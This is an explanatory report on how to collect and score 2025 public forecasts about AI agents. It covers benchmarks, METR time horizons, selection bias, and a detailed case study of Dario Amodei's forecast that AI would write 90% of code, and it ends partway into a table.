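# Scoring public forecasts about AI agents against what happened by the end of 2025

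## AI agents and the forecasts made about them before and during 2025

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or a code editor, with little human help between steps. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before and during 2025, company leaders, researchers and forecasters publicly predicted what agents would be able to do by the end of that year and how widely people would use them. In early 2026, people who checked these predictions against events came to nearly opposite conclusions about their accuracy.

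### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot answers a message and then waits, so a programmer who asks one about a bug still has to paste in the suggested fix, run the program and check whether the bug is gone. An agent also does those steps. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how this works in *Building effective agents*. The model takes an action, such as running a command, and uses the result to choose the next action. It repeats this until the task is finished or it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

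Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand (write the marketing copy, then translate it) and the model carries out each one. In an agent, the model decides what to do next. Many companies call both "agents", so a firm that reports a thousand of them may be counting either. Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, his comment on Anthropic's piece, complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition.

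Coding is the clearest example. When a user reports a fault in an open-source program on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, a coding agent can read the report (called an "issue"), search the project's files for the cause, edit the code and run the project's automated tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Coding is a favourable case because the agent can use tests to find out whether its change worked without asking anyone, but Anthropic still wanted a human to check that a fix suited the wider system.

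Browsing the web is harder to check in this way. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) presented on 23 January 2025 an agent with its own browser, available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. When someone asks Operator to order groceries, it takes a screenshot of the page, chooses a next step, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot. It hands control back to the user for passwords and payment details, asks for approval before submitting an order, and refuses banking transactions. Whether it needed "little human help" was therefore a matter of degree. *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (Axios, 2025) pointed out that the launch demonstrations, such as a dinner reservation and an Instacart order, were all tasks people already do easily without an agent.

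### Where agents stood in January 2025

*Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports how often the model behind OpenAI's Operator succeeded in ten tries at each of several requests. It created a grocery list in a to-do app ten times out of ten, but found a Seattle townhouse that met a buyer's requirements only three times. It found a London concert hall eight times when the prompt gave exact hours and mentioned the site's filters, and three times without those hints. It completed a short text-formatting exercise in an unfamiliar editor four times. Ten tries is a small sample, and OpenAI picked the requests to illustrate known strengths and weaknesses, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single rate. The agent handled repetitive clicking reliably but struggled when a site was new to it or a request was loosely worded.

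Forecasters mostly preferred benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Five benchmarks recur in forecasts about 2025.

- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real GitHub issues from Python projects, which human annotators checked for errors. The score is the share that a system resolves.
- **OSWorld** consists of 361 simple jobs on an ordinary computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. OpenAI gives the human success rate as 72.4%.
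- **RE-Bench** consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, for example speeding up code that runs on a graphics chip. Zero is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, so a system can score above 1.
- **Cybench** consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which entrants look for weaknesses in programs. The usual score counts only tasks that the system completes from start to finish without guidance.
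- **FrontierMath** consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. It tests technical reasoning more than agency.

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, an update on a forecasting survey, describes the FrontierMath problems as taking expert mathematicians hours or days, with less than a 1% chance of a lucky guess. But Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, has since acknowledged in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

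Epoch AI also gives the best scores available to forecasters. Several changed within weeks because in December 2024 OpenAI announced results for o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The table shows the scores before and after these changes. The later OSWorld score, reported by OpenAI, is for Operator's model, not o3.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3's results | Best score by late January 2025 |
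|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% |

Forecasters writing in early December 2024 and in late January 2025 thus faced rather different problems, although both were making "forecasts for 2025". The FrontierMath jump is also less certain than it looks. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, and Epoch AI's best result for o3 in its own tests was about 18.7%.

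### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed a different measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran each AI model about eight times on every task. The quickest task takes a person a few seconds. One of the longest, making a program that simulates financial trades run thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

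For each model they then fitted a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a skilled person needs:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. The parameter β controls how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t (with natural logarithms) gives h · 4^(−1/β), the 80% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% time horizon.

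When 2025 began, the leading public model was OpenAI's o1, with a 50% time horizon of about 40 minutes. It would probably succeed at a task that takes a person nine minutes, such as finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. It would probably fail at one that takes 56 minutes, such as writing a script to convert data from one format to another when the rules must be inferred from examples.

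METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several ways to misread the measure. A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone; agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can do any two-hour piece of office work. The human times also come from people who lacked the background knowledge of someone already on the project. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

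METR also revises its estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, and the estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, rose from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast of a three-hour time horizon for that month would have been wrong on the old suite and right on the new one, even though the model had not changed.

### Who made forecasts

A dated forecast is a public statement about the future with a known author, a known date, and a deadline that the author states or a reader can infer. Forecasts about agents in 2025 differ considerably in form.

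Company leaders tended to make short statements in prose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce. He gave a year but no number, probability or test of what joining the workforce would involve.

Surveys and prediction platforms collect numerical forecasts. The website AI Digest asked 421 people a list of questions about the end of 2025, and their median forecast for the best OSWorld score was 60%. Platforms such as Metaculus collect similar forecasts over a longer period and let people revise them as news comes in.

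Written scenarios present forecasts as a story with dated events. The best known, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and combined figures for revenue and computing power with descriptions of daily life. It predicted that by mid-2025 companies would be advertising agents as personal assistants, and that these would "struggle to get widespread usage".

Researchers more often extended a measured trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. At that rate, it grows about 3.4-fold in a year, which implies a forecast for the end of 2025, though the researchers' own projection was that AI could complete month-long software tasks by around 2030.

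Sceptics also make forecasts, usually that something will not happen. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025*, Cal Newport reports the view of Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, that the language models behind today's agents would never deliver what companies had promised. A good enough agent could have proved this forecast wrong by the end of 2025, but nothing could have proved it right by then, because it has no deadline.

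### Two verdicts on one year

Newport concluded that agents had failed to live up to their hype. He described how ChatGPT agent, into which OpenAI merged Operator in July 2025, spent fourteen minutes on a property website trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a much more favorable assessment in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

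Newport and the AI Futures Project largely agree on the facts. The AI Futures Project also discusses ChatGPT agent and agrees that it struggled to find users, but counts this as a success because *AI 2027* had predicted exactly that. Both accept that coding agents had become good, though Newport complains that nothing equivalent to their skill at programming jobs with many steps arrived for other kinds of work. The same disappointing product counts against a forecast that agents would take on ordinary office tasks, but supports a forecast that they would try and mostly fall short.

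The disagreement is about which claims to score and, to some extent, how strictly to score them. Nobody had said beforehand whether progress at 65% of the predicted pace would count as roughly right or badly late. The choice of claims can even reverse the direction of the error. Epoch AI, which graded the AI Digest survey, found that the forecasters had underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by a wide margin, so looking only at revenue would suggest that the enthusiasts had been too cautious.

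Scoring the forecasts starts with collecting them by a rule that favours neither memorable hits nor embarrassing misses. Each forecast then needs wording precise enough that two people with the same evidence would settle it the same way. The outcome is whatever was true on 31 December 2025, regardless of later events. It makes sense to compute scores and compare them across sources, kinds of claim and horizons only after these steps. In forecasting, a horizon is the time between a forecast and its deadline, which is unrelated to METR's time-horizon measure.

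## Collecting dated forecasts without favouring hits or misses

No complete list of forecasts about AI agents exists, so anyone who scores them works from a sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) repeats an estimate that by 2018 people had made around 1,300 public predictions of the arrival of human-level AI alone. Someone who picks a few dozen statements from that many can reach almost any verdict. Scorers can avoid this by recording every forecast in the same form, from its original wording, and deciding which to include without considering which came true.

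### The record sheet

Summaries change forecasts, usually by accident. In October 2024, Nathan Benaich forecast in the *State of AI Report*, an annual slide deck from the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, that an app or website made by someone who could not code would "go viral (e.g. App Store Top-100)". In Learn Prompting's summary, *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions* (2024), the app had to go viral and break into the App Store Top-100. This turned an example into a second condition, so an app that spread only on Reddit would meet the original forecast but not the summary's version.

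Each row of the sheet records the forecast's exact wording, where it first appeared, a saved copy, the speaker, the date, the deadline, any hedges ("may", "I think"), any probability, and the type of claim. The sheet has no column for the outcome, because someone who has just marked a forecast false will find it harder to record its hedges fairly.

The table shows the sheet filled in for three forecasts. The first two come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, the latest of her yearly collections, and the third from Benaich's 2024 report. A real sheet would quote each sentence in full.

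| Field | Amodei | McLau | State of AI Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core wording | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | An o-series model "solves a millennium prize math problem in 2025" | A paper by an AI Scientist "is accepted at a major ML conference or workshop" |
| Speaker | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Aidan McLau, AI researcher | Nathan Benaich, investor |
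| Date | March 2025 | 2024, exact day still to find | 10 October 2024 |
| Deadline | June to September 2025 | End of 2025 | October 2025, inferred from the yearly grading |
| Hedges | Unknown until someone restores the missing words | "i think", "likely" | None |
| Probability | None | 0.6 | None |
| Type of claim | Adoption | Capability | Single event |

Amodei's column in the sheet is unfinished. The words omitted at the ellipsis might include a hedge, and "the code" might mean Anthropic's code or everyone's, so someone has to check the full remarks. The sheet records both ends of his range, June and September, because choosing only one would mean judging the forecast while collecting it.

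McLau's forecast is the most carefully stated of the three, with a number and a clear deadline. The o-series are OpenAI's reasoning models, and the Millennium Prize Problems are mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each. But because the forecast is about mathematics, whether it belongs on a list about agents depends on the inclusion rule.

### Fixing the rule first

Ideally the collector writes the inclusion rule before the outcomes exist. Someone who starts in 2026 already knows roughly how 2025 went, so the best available substitute is to choose sources rather than individual statements. For example, a rule might admit every forecast about agents with a deadline in 2025 that the chief executives of five named companies made in signed essays or recorded interviews between January 2024 and June 2025. This rule doesn't depend on results, and a second person could apply it and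 get nearly the same list. The collector also keeps the rejected statements, with the reason for each, so that other people can object.

If too many forecasts meet the rule, drawing a random sample is better than picking the most interesting. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, which checked the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions about 2009, started with ten drawn at random. Armstrong later asked volunteers to judge all 172.

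A good selection rule can still produce an awkward sample. Dan Luu wanted to compare forecasting methods that worked with ones that did not, and took the forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but all of them had poor records. Luu then added, from memory, forecasters with decent records, and warned readers that this second group was not chosen independently. That seems fine as long as nobody pools the two groups and reports a single success rate.

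### What a collection of notable quotes can show

Taylor calls the collection a "convenience sample" of readily available forecasts, with a preference for specific, near-term claims. Of its twelve graded forecasts about 2025, Taylor marked one correct, one partly correct, and ten false to some degree. Nine of those ten predicted too much. The tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated language models.

Taylor warns of a selection effect in which the forecasts collected are not typical of the forecasts made, because people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive things soon. Suppose 20 of 100 forecasters expect something dramatic and are all wrong, while the other 80 expect little and are all right. If half of the dramatic forecasts are quoted but only one in twenty of the others, the collector finds ten dramatic forecasts and four others. Of the forecasts collected, 71%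 are wrong, although only 20% of the forecasters were.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why dull forecasts go unrecorded. People mostly say what they think others don't already believe, and events that seem close worry them more than distant ones. Experts may also have joined the field because they were optimistic about it. Collectors also overlook what AI Impacts calls reverse predictions, which say that something won't happen by a given date. Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing Test by 2029, and one dataset counted the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor.

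This last problem is serious for any list with a deadline at the end of 2025. Such a list would include a forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2025 but leave out Andrew Ng's statement, quoted by Taylor, that it is still decades away. Ng's statement implied that it would not arrive in 2025, but counting every such implication would fill the list with easy successes. A reasonable compromise is to count a reverse forecast only when its author addressed the same claim and the same date, as Kapor did.

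The size of these biases is uncertain. In a comparison it described as rough, AI Impacts found that surveys put human-level AI zero to two decades later than voluntary public statements did. Surveys should be less biased, since people who agree to take part answer whether or not they have anything striking to say. Because the figure concerns human-level AI, only its direction carries over to forecasts about agents in 2025.

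Taylor's collection is still useful because it preserves wording that would be tedious to find and shows that several prominent people were far too optimistic about 2025. However, it cannot show what share of all forecasts were too optimistic.

### What a complete series can show

The alternative is to take everything that one source published. The State of AI Report (2026) reports 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses on 69 forecasts from its 2018 to 2025 editions. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if a partial counts as half. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 with a verdict and a short reason, and counting the rows gives the same totals. No collector chose among these forecasts, and the list still includes the embarrassing ones.

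The verdicts hold up less well than the arithmetic. Benaich's team does the grading itself, and four of the hits look doubtful:

- In 2021 the forecast was that a small image-recognition model would match the record score with a tenth of the parameters. The model that earned the hit scored 89.53% against 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters.
- Benaich, Chalmers and colleagues (2023), in *State of AI Report 2023*, forecast that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The scorecard now has "acquires or builds", with a note that the 2024 edition broadened the wording. The stated reason for the hit mentions fundraising and in-house chips but no acquisition.
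- The same 2023 edition forecast that an AI-generated song would reach the Billboard top ten or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. The evidence is "Heart on My Sleeve", which came out six months before the forecast, and another song that reached number 27 in Germany.
- The viral app that satisfied the October 2024 forecast was Formula Bot, for its 100,000 visitors overnight. Its founder, Bressler, in *I Turned My Side Project into A $26K/Month SaaS Tool*, dates its first version to July 2022, and No Code MBA's *No code success story* (2023) had already reported the same visitor figure a year before the forecast.

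Without these four, the strict success rate falls from 48% to 42%. This regrading is also unfair because it covers only the hits. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought several of the 2024 forecasts marked as failures were borderline and the team could have given itself seven or eight out of ten.

A success rate also depends on how hard the forecasts were. Benaich's team points out that most of its forecasts concern unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. But outsiders disagree about how hard they are. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) said that the ten forecasts the 2025 edition made for the following year "mostly seem like matters of course". *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* called the same ten aggressive and reported OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro's estimate that about three would come true. Two did, and five more were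 scored as partly right. The second review also recorded probabilities right away, from 5% for an AI-generated video game becoming the most-watched title on Twitch to 80% for an AI-assisted film that won praise and drew a backlash. Probabilities that an outsider records at the time are a much better guide to difficulty than later judgments about what was obvious.

The series provides little evidence about agents in 2025, though. Only the ten forecasts from October 2024 came due that year, and only one of them clearly concerned an agent. It was about the AI Scientist, a system that carries out research and writes it up. The 2025 edition covered agents more, including a forecast about online shopping, but its deadlines fell in autumn 2026. A success rate also doesn't show whether the misses were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Two of the three misses from 2024 were too optimistic, one about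 Apple's research on AI that runs on its own devices and the other about AI-based video games. The third was that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it roughly doubled.

A complete series also reflects its author's reasons for writing it. Brooks, a roboticist, made a series of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year for 32 years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) explains that they were "meant to slow down those expectations" about technology. A high score for Brooks would be evidence about one sceptic, much as a low score for Taylor's quotes is evidence about the sort of forecast that people repeat. Several complete series by authors with different outlooks would be more informative than any one of them. A commenter on Taylor's post suggested a program to gather every checkable prediction from about 100 prominent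 people in AI, which would partly achieve this.

### Faults in a finished list

Errors can occur even under a good rule, and the most familiar comes from headlines that drop a "may". Elon Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence "may happen this year", and if not, "next year for sure". Taylor rightly files this under 2026, the year of the firm claim. A collector relying on a headline that said Musk expected superintelligence in 2025 would list the forecast under the wrong year and overstate his confidence. Altman's sentence about agents joining the workforce also contains a "may". To catch this error, the collector has to compare the verbs and deadlines in the entry with those in the original sentence.

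Vague forecasts tend to be left out because they are hard to grade. The AI Prophecy Index, an online ledger of AI forecasts, marks a prediction right or wrong only when the public record is "specific enough to score", and computes its success rate from those predictions alone. This is defensible, but the rate then covers only the clearest forecasts, and readers can tell only by comparing the number of forecasts listed with the number scored. Armstrong's volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. Dropping the undecided ones would raise the true share from 42% to 48%. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, a later table, is more informative because it gives each prediction's average rating, the spread of ratings and the share of people who could not decide.

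The 56 predictions in the AI Prophecy Index come from three authors, who made 22, 22 and 12 of them. Someone who expects AI to match human researchers by 2027 will probably also expect automated programmers and enormous AI budgets around then, so one mistaken belief can produce many misses. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* gave the extreme example of a thousand predictions about computer speed, made in consecutive minutes, which would almost certainly all succeed or fail together. Counting authors as well as forecasts exposes the problem, and averaging each author's scores before averaging across authors removes much of it. This averaging doesn't help when authors have copied their views from one another.

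A forecast's publication date shows how late it was made. The 2019 State of AI Report came out on 28 June, when half the year had gone, and predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. The largest total, Waymo's, came to 1.45 million. The date alone isn't always enough, because sudden news can raise the starting point for a forecast, as OpenAI's o3 results did for FrontierMath in December 2024. The sheet for a numerical forecast therefore needs the best value known on the day, along with the horizon. In the extreme case, the event that settled the forecast had happened before anyone made it, as with the song and the app in Benaich's record.

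Self-grading is the hardest fault to see from outside, because the forecaster usually knows the subject best and sounds convincing. Kurzweil claimed 102 correct predictions out of 108. Armstrong's direct volunteers found 42% true or weakly true, and a second group of volunteers found only 30%. Part of the gap may come from volunteers who didn't know the latest technology, or from Kurzweil dividing the text into predictions differently. But *Kurzweil's predictions* notes that Kurzweil resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour.

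Sceptics and enthusiasts both grade their own forecasts. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts sixteen of seventeen "high confidence" predictions about 2025 as correct, "by my count", and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Neither is necessarily wrong, but the fact that forecasters graded themselves is soon left out. TIME (2023) reported that five of the nine predictions in the previous year's State of AI Report "turned out to be accurate", without telling readers that this was the forecasters' own verdict. A list should therefore name the grader of every forecast, so that an outsider can regrade a random sample of hits and misses without seeing the original grades.

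## Turning a public statement into a question that can be scored

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, which specify what evidence settles it and how. The outcome assigned under those criteria is the forecast's resolution. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code is a good example because people who agreed on most of the facts still disagreed about whether it came true.

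### What Amodei said

On 10 March 2025, Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its president, Mike Froman, asked whether AI would let people do much more or leave them idle on a basic income. In the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said of programming that "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added, "And then in twelve months, we may be in a world" in which AI "is writing essentially all of the code".

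This fills the gap in the record sheet. The ellipsis in Taylor's version replaced only the word "where", but the quotation starts just after the hedge "I think". "I think we'll be there" also commits the speaker to more than the other half of the statement, "we may be", which is compatible with almost any outcome.

Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, quoted the "may" correctly, but the article's photo caption already left it out and reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code by "this time next year". Anyone scoring the caption would be scoring a forecast he did not make.

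Amodei also said programmers would still decide what the program is for, settle its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it is secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks "eventually" but gave no date. He gave no probability for the 90% claim. Earlier in the conversation he said he was "70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners within a few years, but a grader can't apply that number to the 90% claim.

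### Whose code

Amodei didn't specify in his full remarks whose code he meant, but the context suggests everyone's, since Froman had asked about jobs in general and Amodei went on to say that the same thing would happen "in every industry". Fore took him to mean all code. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, apparently did too, because he replied the next day that the share would be more like 20% to 30%. The best argument for the narrower reading is that Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was generalising from Anthropic's own experience.

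If he meant everyone's code, the forecast was far too high. Nobody measures all the code in the world, but *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) collects several partial figures. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar number. A study in *Science* (January 2026) estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, and less in other countries. The company figures are executives' estimates, and the study covers one programming language. Still, all of them would have to be too low by a factor of three for the forecast to be right.

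*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is the most careful attempt to settle the question. Redwood interpreted the forecast as a claim about code at Anthropic and called this choice charitable, which it is, because Anthropic makes the tool and its engineers have strong reasons to use it heavily.

### Which code

Programmers write a lot of code that they run once and throw away, such as a script that draws a single graph. Other code gets merged into a shared code base that colleagues use or the company deploys. In October 2025 Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged at Anthropic, and around 90% on a minority of teams. AI's share of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once, was probably nearer 90% than 50%, but it was hard to measure.

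Redwood Research took the forecast to cover code from the sort of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what they commit to the company's repositories. It excluded code that models produce during their own training, synthetic data and probably scripts that nobody merges. It counted large amounts of code that no one would have bothered to write without AI, such as web pages for viewing experimental results, as long as a human employee might plausibly have written it.

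That last choice helps the forecaster a lot. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines a week, and an agent starts adding 9,000 lines a week of tests, tools and displays. AI then writes 90% of the code, even though the engineer still writes as much as before.

The 50% estimate also has weaknesses. It rests on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It has no published method, and its author had predicted that the forecast would fail. One Anthropic employee had claimed 90% at a conference, which Redwood Research judged plainly false. Later evidence mostly supports the estimate. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. A straight line between those points passes through about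 40% in September 2025. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, but the forecast could have been right about merged code only if the share had reached 90% by September 2025 and then probably fallen back.

### Which date

Amodei's forecast of three to six months, made on 10 March 2025, covers 10 June to 10 September. The fair deadline is 10 September, because a forecast with a range hasn't failed until the range is over. Redwood Research instead turned the range into a probability. It used a midpoint of four and a half months, which implied roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and estimated its own advantage over Amodei at a little over one bit.

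The deadline sets the date that the evidence must describe, so Amodei's forecast should be scored on the share in September 2025, even if the best figures for that month come out a year later. Redwood Research wrote a little over seven months after the forecast, so it gave Amodei an extra month and still found that the threshold had not been met.

The twelve-month part came due on 10 March 2026. It therefore falls outside any verdict on 2025, whatever one makes of the "may".

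### Amodei's defence

Amodei defended his prediction. Redwood Research quotes him in September 2025 saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people "thought it was falsified because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In a later conversation with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, he said that "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with" the prediction was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was the case "on many teams", though "not uniformly".

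He was right that keeping the engineers did not falsify the forecast. In March he had worried about jobs and expected AI eventually to do everything people can do, in every industry, but he gave no date for that. He expected programmers to become more productive for as long as some of the work still needed them. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes him as saying that at 90% "you need just as many software engineers", who edit the code, write the hardest tenth or supervise several models.

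The defence doesn't work for the share itself. A range that starts at 70% includes values that would make the forecast false, and "many teams" is a weaker claim than the original even if Amodei only meant Anthropic. Redwood Research concluded that the forecast had probably failed even on the charitable reading. It was more troubled that Amodei had called the forecast true and left journalists to repeat it, and it asked Anthropic to publish the figure and explain what it measured.

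### Late, or wrong?

The company's figures remained unclear at first. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of everyone else's at Anthropic, but a spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, separated the two counts. The figure of more than 80% for May covered lines merged into production. According to a footnote, the "90% or more" in leaders' public statements also included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research had drawn the same distinction eight months earlier. The footnote adds that the merged figure errs on the low side, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because some of the remaining lines come from other software, not from people. Headlines about the document still used different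 numbers. The Decoder ran *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and The Next Web ran *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The clearest figure appeared in November 2026 in Anthropic's amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code that September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). A prospectus deserves more trust than an interview because companies can be sued over false statements in one. If "contributions" means roughly the same as merged lines, the share passed 90% between May and September 2026, about 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. He had allowed six months, and Redwood Research had guessed nine to fifteen.

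So at Anthropic the forecast came true late. It still resolves as false, because a forecast without a deadline can hardly fail. The delay should be recorded in a separate column, because someone who expected the right thing about a year too early understood coding agents better than someone who expected a thing that never happened.

Nobody seems to have measured AI's share of new code worldwide well enough to say whether or when it passed 90%. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, was planned as mockery of the forecast on its first anniversary, but it concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines or more. It suggested that people were perhaps writing as many lines as a year earlier, while AI produced ten times that amount for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built, which would make AI's share 91%. This is an impression and not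 a measurement, and the *Science* study had found 29% only two months before. But the study looked at one language on one site, and the amount of code was growing very quickly. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

### A share of code is not a gain in productivity

Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, rather than ten times as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

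Anthropic's later figures are higher, but they vary widely by measure. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026, it had asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Claude Mythos Preview model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that if each line of code is as good as before 2025, eight times the code implies that Anthropic's researchers work more than twice as fast with AI. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

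By the third quarter, the average amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the prospectus that Europa Press described. If Claude's share were only just above 90%, the remaining code, nearly a tenth of the total, would be more than four times what an engineer produced in 2024. It seems unlikely that people typed that much. More probably, Claude's share was well above 90%, or other software generated much of the rest. When the share is this high, we can infer very little from it about how much work people still do.

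Other measures from the same months look quite different. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "led" 26% of that work in September, when it wrote more than 90% of the code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

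Engineers became more productive, but not ten times as productive. Neither fact should affect how a grader scores the forecast, because Amodei was predicting the share of code AI would write.

### Two verdicts on Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast

Amodei's graders at least had the same transcript. Two graders reached opposite verdicts on a June 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026.

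The AI Prophecy Index marked the forecast as confirmed. It added up revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud business (more than $75 billion in the 2025 financial year), Google Cloud (running at more than $70 billion a year by the end of 2025) and Amazon's AWS ($128.7 billion in 2025), for a total of over $270 billion, though it acknowledged that the companies don't report AI revenue separately. Another reviewer, who had Claude do most of the analysis in March 2026, counted only AI sales, found at most $60 billion and called the forecast Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. A reader objected that falling short by less than a factor of two was not so bad with months still to go, and the reviewer agreed the rating was a bit harsh and softened it.

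The cloud count can't be a sensible reading of the forecast, because that total had almost certainly passed $100 billion by the time Aschenbrenner wrote. Anyone can check this from the tracker's own numbers. Azure grew 34% in its 2025 financial year, so it had brought in about $56 billion the year before. Google Cloud grew 48%, so its annualized revenue was about $48 billion at the end of 2024. AWS is the largest of the three.

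Counting AI sales is closer to what "AI revenue" means, but it still leaves open which revenue figure to use and whose sales to count. The market-research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $65 billion in July 2026. Its actual revenue over the twelve months to the end of June was under $21 billion, judging by Sacra's quarterly and yearly figures. Both numbers fall short if one company had to reach $100 billion. If the forecast was about the whole industry, adding other companies' AI sales might take the annualized total past that mark. The graders' paraphrases don't settle this, since one has "major tech companies" reaching an annual figure and the other has an unspecified "run rate". Whoever resolves the forecast has to check Aschenbrenner's essay to see whose revenue it meant.

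### Writing two readings

A workable rule is to write a strict and a charitable reading of each forecast and score both. The strict reading is what an ordinary listener would have understood on the day of the statement, and the charitable reading is the most favourable one that listener could still have accepted. If neither reading allows a score, the grader should list the forecast as unscorable instead of guessing.

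Applied to Amodei's remarks, the rule gives the following.

| Statement and reading | What counts | Deadline | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
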